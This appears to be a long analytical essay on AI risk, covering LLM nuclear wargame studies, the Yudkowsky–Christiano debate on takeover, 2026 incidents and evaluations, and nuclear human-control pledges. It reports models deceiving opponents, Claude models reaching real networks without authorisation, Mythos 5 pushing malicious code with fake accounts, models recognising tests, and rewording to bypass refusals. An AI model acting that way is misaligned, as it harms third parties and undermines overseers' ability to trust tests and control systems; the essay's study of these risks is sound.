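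Claude's record was misleading in a different way. Of its actions that scored below 200, 84% matched its signals, but 70% of those that scored between 200 and 500 were more forceful than it had announced. Payne told Axios that it was surprising how easily the models "grasped the potential of deception" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). An opponent that judged Claude by its honesty at low stakes would have made the same mistake as the victims in Perret and colleagues' model of trust, where an exploiter cooperates only until its partner stops checking.

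### Was it the deadline?

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance of this would have been about 3%. That is decent evidence that GPT-5.2 played differently in games with deadlines than in games without them, but it doesn't show that the deadlines were the reason.

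The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, and those scenarios also had different stakes. In one, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". The mining scenario is better evidence because its text does not mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still crossed the nuclear threshold in both games it played there. But even in that scenario, the players were told that the loser would get nothing.

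A known final turn was probably not enough by itself to cause the change. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself without a deadline, both sides knew the game had a 40-turn limit and one was slowly losing territory, but neither went beyond nuclear signalling in the full 40 turns. The change may therefore require both a final turn and a large loss attached to it. Payne could separate the two effects by running the same scenario with and without a deadline, much as Dal Bó kept the payoffs fixed while changing the chance of another round.

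The scoring also rewards force. A player who attacks cities gains territory, and the result counts as mutual destruction only if both players choose all-out war on the same turn. Payne finds it "somewhat alarming" that no player ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, but under these rules a concession usually gives up territory for nothing in return.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a looser game in which AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. Two nuclear states in a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the dispute escalated to nuclear war. They suggest that the goals of a game, rather than the model's disposition, cause escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m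 Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, put more weight on training text full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each game cannot settle the question. If they are right, the finding is only partly reassuring, because a government in a real crisis would also have goals and would probably tell its AI adviser about them.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations that were less dramatic than Payne's. Nuclear use in them was usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage.

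### The same question five times

A leader who asks a model for advice would also want to know whether it would give the same advice if asked again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* with 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Of these, 76 are about how far a state should escalate in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts, then put each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

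In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time.

A model's five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers varied partly because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets the model's answers vary at random. A government could get steadier advice by reducing the randomness, but that might only hide how close the model had been to recommending something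 else.

Because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary, a single answer is a poor test. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time on a given prompt, a tester who asks once will miss it 80% of the time, and one who asks five times will still miss it 33% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester would have to ask 14 times, or 149 times if the model recommends it only 2% of the time.

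Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that the gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy.

No human experts answered the same questions, so the results cannot show whether the models are less consistent than people. Scale AI, which worked on the benchmark with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also warns in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) against using it to rank models by their fitness for nuclear advice.

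### Asking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models the same question in different languages. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a ten-round contest for a resource, with the first nine rounds already written. The rival had no nuclear weapons, so a launch would win at no risk. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often two of the models launched.

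| Share of the resource (adviser's side, rival) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55% | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 30%, 30% | 93% | 17% | 100% | 93% |
| 55%, 10% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

In the last row, Claude's side would have won without launching. The other two Claude models also launched less often in Japanese than in English wherever they had launched in English. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese when its side was already winning. The remaining five models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language.

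The language the model reasoned in affected its launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. When the prompt was in English and its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched 40% of the time if it was given no instruction about which language to reason in. It launched 37% of the time when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese and 93% of the time when told to reason in English. Asking the model to write out its analysis in English more than doubled the launch rate, and an official might make that request without much thought.

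Claude's reasoning in Japanese mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths more often. Touchent suggests that Japanese carries associations with nuclear suffering that English lacks. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody outside the companies can examine the training text. Another Claude model translated the prompts, which could have introduced small differences. But translation cannot explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because both of those tests used the same English prompt.

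All three sets of tests included GPT-5.2. It rarely reached the nuclear threshold in Payne's games without deadlines, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' tests, and launched at least 93% of the time in Touchent's. None of these figures is a general launch rate because, as with reactor software, a test record is evidence only about situations like those in the test. A deadline, a goal or an opponent that can't retaliate seems to be enough to make a situation too different for the record to apply.

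### Is role-play evidence?

A model's behaviour in role-play may not predict its behaviour in deployment. Nobody dies when a model launches a missile in a game, and a model that has been told to win may launch as a game tactic. League and Dawson note that wargames also push human players towards action in a way that real life does not. Touchent had to present the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

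The launch rates in these studies are not forecasts of what the models would do in a real crisis. But if a nuclear strike in a game is weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis, so is restraint over 40 turns, and a government would be left with almost no evidence.

The refusals also offer less protection than they seem to, since a change of wording was enough to get around them. Military planners routinely present serious questions as exercises. A model that behaved well only when the stakes were real would have to distinguish real crises from exercises, and a good exercise looks real. In November 1979, officers at NORAD could not tell from their screens that the attack they were seeing was a test.

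Advisory systems would also differ from the models in these studies, because their operators would add instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system in the form people will use. That would make the evidence more relevant, though it would still come from simulated crises.

### Newer models

Developers have released newer models since these tests, as Payne expected, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the deadline games with them. The closest work is an informal experiment, Fitoussi's *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026). In one scenario, a country can save 1,000 of its own civilians from a missile attack only by launching a strike that will kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this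 pattern, and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version of it.

This is weak evidence about nuclear decisions, since the scenario involves a single strike on a missile battery and Fitoussi ran it partly for fun. But it suggests that a result for one model may not hold for another from the same company and generation. Payne's 21 games cannot show whether a newer model would be calmer or more aggressive than GPT-5.2 as a deadline approaches. Daniels and Tudor favour restarting the count after a change to safety software, and under that rule each new model would begin with no record.

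## Handing control to advanced AI: must the first attempt succeed?

Developers can withdraw a language model that gives bad advice in a simulated crisis, but they could not withdraw a system that had taken control from them. Using such a system for the first time would be a one-shot and irreversible decision, and the developers might not know they were making it.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that this "first critical try" has to succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The argument has four main steps:

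1. A misaligned system capable enough to overpower humanity would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to correct it.
2. Developers can't train such a system by letting it attack them and penalising the attacks. They have to train it while its failures are harmless, then rely on the result when they no longer are.
3. Good behaviour at the harmless level may not carry over to the dangerous one.
4. Developers can't escape the problem by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one within a few years.

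The third step needs the most defence. A weak system never has a real chance to defeat its developers, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. Researchers can stage such a chance, but Yudkowsky expects that training against the staged version would produce only a superficial fix, which would fail in a far more capable system. A system might also learn to look well behaved to deceive its testers. Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but they invented contraception once they became clever enough.

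Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that the methods might even be simple. He would accept a system that did something extremely powerful with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a far lower standard than regulators set for the reactor software at Sizewell B.

### Where Christiano disagrees

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and once led alignment work at OpenAI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that AI systems could irreversibly disempower humanity and that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argues that developers can learn from experiments and failures before that try.

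One reason is that he expects no large jump between harmless and dangerous systems. Developers train AI continuously as it improves, so each system should resemble the one before. Training also rewards impressive results, which makes it hard for a system to hide most of its ability until the decisive moment. Before anyone has a system that can design world-changing technology, they will have one that can do something slightly less impressive.

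Christiano also thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can study those next. He considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because nobody steered it, and thinks animal breeding is a better one because breeders select for the temperament they want.

The two therefore disagree on the third step, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose advanced AI has 20 serious alignment problems, and each has the same independent chance of appearing only once a system is dangerous. If that chance is 1%, developers have an 82% chance of encountering all 20 problems beforehand. If it is 10%, they have a 12% chance. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems appear later than deception does. If each problem also had a 50% chance of appearing only once the system was dangerous,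 the chance of encountering them all beforehand would be about one in a million. A problem that appears late is not necessarily fatal, since somebody may have foreseen it, but nobody would have tested the solution on the actual problem.

Experience with today's models can't show whether a more powerful one will be safe, because good behaviour that carries over smoothly through ten generations may not carry over to the first model that could take control from humans. But evidence of smooth progress does make a sudden break less likely than it would be if models changed unpredictably at every step. Christiano seems right that Yudkowsky's confidence goes well beyond his arguments.

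Christiano's one large concession is that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment. Developers would then get information from repeated attempts without being forced to use it, as the Army did with its Patriot tests.

### Near-misses in 2026

The case for gradual deployment is that weaker systems fail visibly and people then make changes. Several incidents in 2026 fit this description. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

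Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for more incidents. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while collecting material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

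After an agent it was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

This is fairly good evidence for Christiano's view that people learn from failures, but weaker evidence that they learn in time, since the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The models also left readable records, and a system that could conceal its actions might leave fewer.

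### Christiano's forecast

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By this he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that neither an ordinary person nor a president could stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

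In a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put it well above 10% if developers didn't take precautions that significantly slowed them down. He also gave about a one in three chance that, at the current pace, somebody would build superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a more than 30% chance that building it at full speed would lead to one.

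The numbers are Christiano's judgement, not measurements. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. His numbers don't imply that he now accepts Yudkowsky's third step, since many small advances can still be dangerous if they follow each other too quickly. If a generation of models lasted three months, a fault that took seven months to find would be in a system already two generations out of date.

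Christiano also worries that developers could not easily stop partway. If one of them built a very powerful system and delayed using it for safety reasons, somebody might steal the system or the methods behind it. He therefore wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution along the way. That would mean relying on those systems' work before anyone had established that they could be trusted.

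### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

People can hand control to an AI system in two ways. They hand over decisions when they approve the system's choices without real review, and they hand over trust when the system could do them serious harm and they could not stop it.

People can hand over decisions to an AI system without placing much trust in it, and the reverse is also possible. A bank that has an AI agent write all its software may still decide what every program is for, but it is trusting the agent not to hide a back door. A city that lets an AI system choose which roads to repair has handed over decisions but very little trust, because the council can see the results and change the plan next year.

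The first critical try comes when people must trust a system that could take control if it tried, regardless of who has formal authority. Keeping a human in the loop is only a partial safeguard, because human approval limits only the actions that the system submits for approval, and a system that controls its own servers may not need to submit any. Even an AI adviser that is honest, obedient and unable to overpower anyone might have such poor judgement that no president should follow its advice about a nuclear launch.

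Trusting AI with control may never feel like a decision. A laboratory might let AI agents write code, then put them in charge of its network security, then ask them to design the next model. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, so the laboratory could pass the critical point without noticing.

A sceptic could fairly object that this describes ordinary life. A company's employees could ruin it if they all acted together, yet nobody says that the shareholders have given up control. Trust is therefore a matter of degree. Shareholders are reasonably safe because thousands of different people would have to agree on a plan and keep it secret. Thousands of copies of one model are much less independent, since a fault in one is probably a fault in all.

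Using different models to check each other might help, but Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to cooperate against their human supervisors. Christiano thinks developers could train systems to compete at finding flaws in each other's proposals, so that the check would not depend on the systems' goals.

### What people can take back

Most uses of AI today are reversible, but the degree depends on how people release the system and how much they come to rely on it.

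| Decision | How people could reverse it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a model on the developer's own servers | Switch off access | Whatever the model had already done |
| Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | No reliable way, because anyone may have a copy | Every copy, including altered ones |
| Replacing trained staff with a model | Hire and train people again | Lost skills, and a gap while people relearn them |
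| Running a model that could seize control | Only if the model did not prevent it | Possibly nothing that people could still change |

A developer can move down this table without choosing to if someone steals the model's weights, because nobody can then withdraw the model. Security is therefore very important to Christiano's argument for pausing early, since a pause preserves the choice only if nobody else can take the system and carry on.

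Dependence builds up more slowly. Suppose returning to human staff would cost an agency 5 in the first year but 60 after five years, when the experienced people have left. A newly discovered fault that would cost 30 would justify withdrawing the system in the first year but not after five years. The agency could still switch the system off then, but doing so would cost more than the fault.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. This is sensible, because monitoring that finds a problem a day later can be good enough for reversible threats but useless for irreversible ones.

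### Safe because it is limited

If nobody can build a track record at the dangerous level, developers must rely on something else. At present, that is mostly their models being too weak to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

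A model's limited ability is a good safeguard while it lasts. A model that can't take over won't cause that failure whatever its goals are, just as a bomb stored without its nuclear capsule can't cause a nuclear explosion. But developers are working hard to make models more capable, which would remove this safeguard.

Showing that the limit still holds is also getting harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that Anthropic's report covers, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that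 speeds up AI research, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them had been low.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, developers have to show that it would not do harm even though it could. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests for this as still at an early stage. One of AISI's own tests went wrong in July 2026.

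The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately left on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

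Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Either the model did not believe this, or its claim that the targets were part of the test was more an excuse for attacking than a reason.

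Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement could be due to better training or to the models recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

Clean test results are weaker evidence that a model is good if bad models can often recognise tests. Suppose a model is equally likely to be good or bad. A good model never attacks, while a bad one attacks in half of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. If the bad model never recognises a test, ten clean results raise the odds that the model is good to 1,024 to 1. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, ten clean results raise the odds only to about 1.7 to 1. If it recognises every test, the odds stay at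 1 to 1.

A model that mentions a test is not necessarily behaving well because of it. Mythos 5 apparently justified attacking on the grounds that it was in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves much less weight if the model has recognised the test. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment tests.

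### Stopping a release

Tests can still catch some problems before a model is released. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Press reports described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

This is how a check should work. OpenAI found the problem while it could still decide against a release, and delay cost it money but left it able to release something later. The decision shows that the company was willing to act on a bad result, but it does not show how many faults the tests missed.

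Repeated attempts could weaken such a check, as they can with reactor software. If a test wrongly passes a misaligned model 10% of the time, and a developer tests five versions without fixing the underlying fault, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's later model passed this way, but when a developer reports only the final result, outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

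A check before public release comes too late for some risks, because the company is already using the model internally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier Claude model went through a new 24-hour review before wider internal use, but its most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were monitoring it. The paper recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them continuously and requiring renewed authorisation along the way. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing one model when it goes public.

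### Inspectors inside the laboratory

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access to its internal systems much like an employee's, and that it could not veto their risk analysis. Continuing access lets inspectors see training methods and internal use as well as finished models. It also provides some of the usual benefits of repetition, because inspectors can compare one month with the next and check whether the company fixed the problems they found.

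Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These are reasonable objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker objections to involving it at all, since even an inspector with no power to stop anything can publish a warning that the company would rather keep quiet.

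The warning's usefulness depends on what the inspector can publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed this and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence shows.

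Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors can legally order a bank to change course. If METR concluded that the next training run might produce a system nobody could withdraw, it could say so publicly, but Anthropic would still decide whether to start the run.

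## Government pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch

METR can at least look inside Anthropic and publish a warning. No outsider can look inside a nuclear command system to check that a person still decides whether to launch, so governments have made public promises instead. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. It has none from Israel or North Korea. These are the main ones:

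| Date | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | UK | It will ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| August 2022 | US, UK and France | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | US | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
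| November 2024 | US and China (Biden and Xi) | They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| After a UN resolution of December 2024 | Pakistan | It supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |
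| November 2025 | China | It is essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | US | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |

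The last two come from reports to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The American pledge has therefore survived a change of president, which is mildly encouraging.

The joint paper of August 2022 went to an earlier conference of the same kind and does not mention AI, as Shanahan notes. The US State Department included similar wording in a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not refer to nuclear weapons. In 2024, the US, the UK, France and Pakistan all endorsed a document from a summit in South Korea that used the wording again.

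### The decision and what leads up to it

Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data, calculates that an attack is 95% likely and recommends one of three responses, which the president accepts after three minutes. This would satisfy both the Biden and Xi statement and India's, because a human made the decision. The passage on human action in section 1638 would not restrict the program either, because it concerns carrying out the president's decision.

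The 2022 paper goes further by also covering actions critical to informing the decision. But an officer who passes on the program's assessment without being able to check it could count as "involvement", and each government can decide for itself which actions are "critical". The 2026 American wording drops the reference to critical actions. It could be stricter, or it could require only one person somewhere in the process.

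According to the Arms Control Association, there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them. That definition suits a Patriot battery, but not a program that only gives advice. Russia has objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. The objection is reasonable, although Russia's own term, "decisive role", is no clearer. Pakistan's pledge, however, depends on "meaningful human control".

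Most of these pledges would allow the Soviet Perimeter system as Hoffman describes it, in which the leaders switch it on and officers in a bunker decide whether to launch. The narrowest pledges might even allow the fully automatic version that Korobushin described, since the leaders could say that they made the decision when they switched it on. That version would be much harder to reconcile with the 2022 paper, because no human would control the execution.

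The pledges are also vague about which human is in control. Most would be kept even if a general launched under pre-delegated authority or a president launched because of a false alarm.

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also asked them to tell other countries, voluntarily, how they carry out those policies.

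The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the votes against came from six nuclear-armed states (the US, Russia, the UK, France, Israel and North Korea) and from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for the demand, although seven had said or would soon say something similar.

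RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their reasons. France, the UK and the US objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan said the text left out risks outside command systems and did not account for differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose.

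Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the US also opposed a resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US objected more broadly to international rules, warning of a regime designed to bring "centralized control over a critical technology".

The votes suggest that nuclear states prefer promises they can word and interpret themselves. They don't prove that the pledges are insincere, since a government can intend to keep its president in charge and still object to a text that covers its whole command system and asks for details. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

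The resolution is not legally binding, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Direct talks between the United States and China may be more promising. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that China would not engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence but seemed "more interested in the case of AI". As of July 2026, though, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear states on putting the principle of human control into practice.

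### What inspectors could check

No treaty gives anyone the right to check these pledges. If one did, inspectors could visit a missile base to see whether the crew must physically act to fire a missile, and watch an exercise to see who passes on the order. A state that wanted to remove a physical step would have to rebuild equipment at many sites, which is harder to hide than a software change. The promise to keep humans in control of execution is therefore probably the easiest to verify.

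Inspectors would learn much less about how the crew would behave, because a crew that always obeys the computer looks the same as one that would question it. If Perimeter is normally off, as Korobushin said, a system like it could also pass every peacetime inspection and then operate automatically in a crisis.

The promise about informing the decision would be even harder to check. An inspector would have to trace every assessment that might reach the president, including intelligence reports from ordinary military networks. No rival is likely to grant that much access, and the software could change the day after an inspection.

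Without inspections, a pledge is weak evidence because a government that planned to break it would probably still make it. Suppose a government that intends to keep the pledge makes it 95% of the time, and one that doesn't makes it 80% of the time. If a rival was 90% confident beforehand that the government would keep humans in control, the pledge should raise that confidence only to about 91%.

There are two reasons to expect states to keep these pledges. Leaders rarely want to give up their own authority. A secret automatic system also can't deter an attack, so a state that wanted one for deterrence would have to reveal it and publicly break its pledge. A government is most tempted to cheat when it mainly wants to reassure itself that it could retaliate, which may be why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

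A country's own legislature is better placed than a foreign inspector to check whether the government keeps its pledge, and Section 1638 at least gives Congress a standard to hold the Pentagon to. But there are too few people to do the checking. Congress's auditors found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

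### AI in warning and planning

Most of the disagreement is about AI that assists a human decision, since hardly anyone defends letting AI make the final one. Shanahan, who is worried about the risks, accepts that AI could improve early warning, track an adversary's weapons more consistently and help verify arms control agreements. Supporters hope that faster analysis would give leaders more time to think. The general in charge of US nuclear forces told the Senate in 2025 that AI would stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

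Better warning would be valuable, but its effect depends on how officers respond to it. In the earlier example of a single warning sensor, only about 0.1% of alarms were real. If AI reduced false alarms tenfold, about 1% of alarms would be real, so officers would still need to doubt nearly all of them.

Suppose that over a million hours the old system gives 1,000 false alarms and officers catch 99% of them, so 10 get through. The new system gives 100, but officers trust it more and catch only 80%, so 20 get through. The new system is safer than the old one only if officers catch more than 90% of its false alarms.

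Automation bias makes such a drop plausible. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Trained warning officers may be more careful than these participants, but they would also face a ten-minute deadline, which the participants did not.

RSIS warns of a different danger, missed attacks. An enemy could tamper with the data used to train a warning system so that it ignored a particular threat, and perhaps nobody would notice until a crisis. Cutting false alarms would then make the system look more reliable while the "always" half of the always/never dilemma got worse.

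Using AI to speed up analysis may not give leaders more time to deliberate. If it saved two minutes, a president with ten minutes to decide would have twelve. But RSIS warns that fast output could reduce the time for deliberation and diplomacy, because people may feel they have to act at the same speed. AI can't lengthen a missile's flight, so it can save only the few minutes that people now spend on analysis, when they might notice an error.

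The scenario that most worries Shanahan is one country using AI to find another's submarines and mobile missile launchers. These weapons are the most likely to survive a first strike, so their owner would be less confident that it could still retaliate if it waited. In the earlier calculation for a leader deciding whether to launch on warning, cutting the chance of later retaliation from 90% to 50% reduces how certain the leader must be of an attack before launching, from 91% to 67%. One country's surveillance could therefore make another's president quicker to launch, even if both countries kept their pledges.

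Shanahan also judged in 2025 that language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved, but their inconsistent answers in simulated crises are a reason to remain cautious. Staff may use a chatbot for routine work without realising that the result could later inform a nuclear decision.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, revealed an incident from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. A false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military, which made plans to intercept the ship.

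*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other report.

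Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is hard to judge from outside. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which seems a safer claim.

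Humans caught the machine's error, but only at the last moment. The analyst had missed it, and commanders had treated the report as accurate. The officials who found it had access to the intelligence behind the report, and the operation was slow enough for them to check it. A president deciding whether to launch might have only minutes and might rely on aides who had seen only the finished report. Missiles also can't turn back after launch, as aircraft can.

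The incident can't show how often people catch such errors. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and an error that nobody catches may never become public. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that it is also unclear what prompted the officials to look again. If they did so by chance, the catch is little evidence that people would catch the next error.

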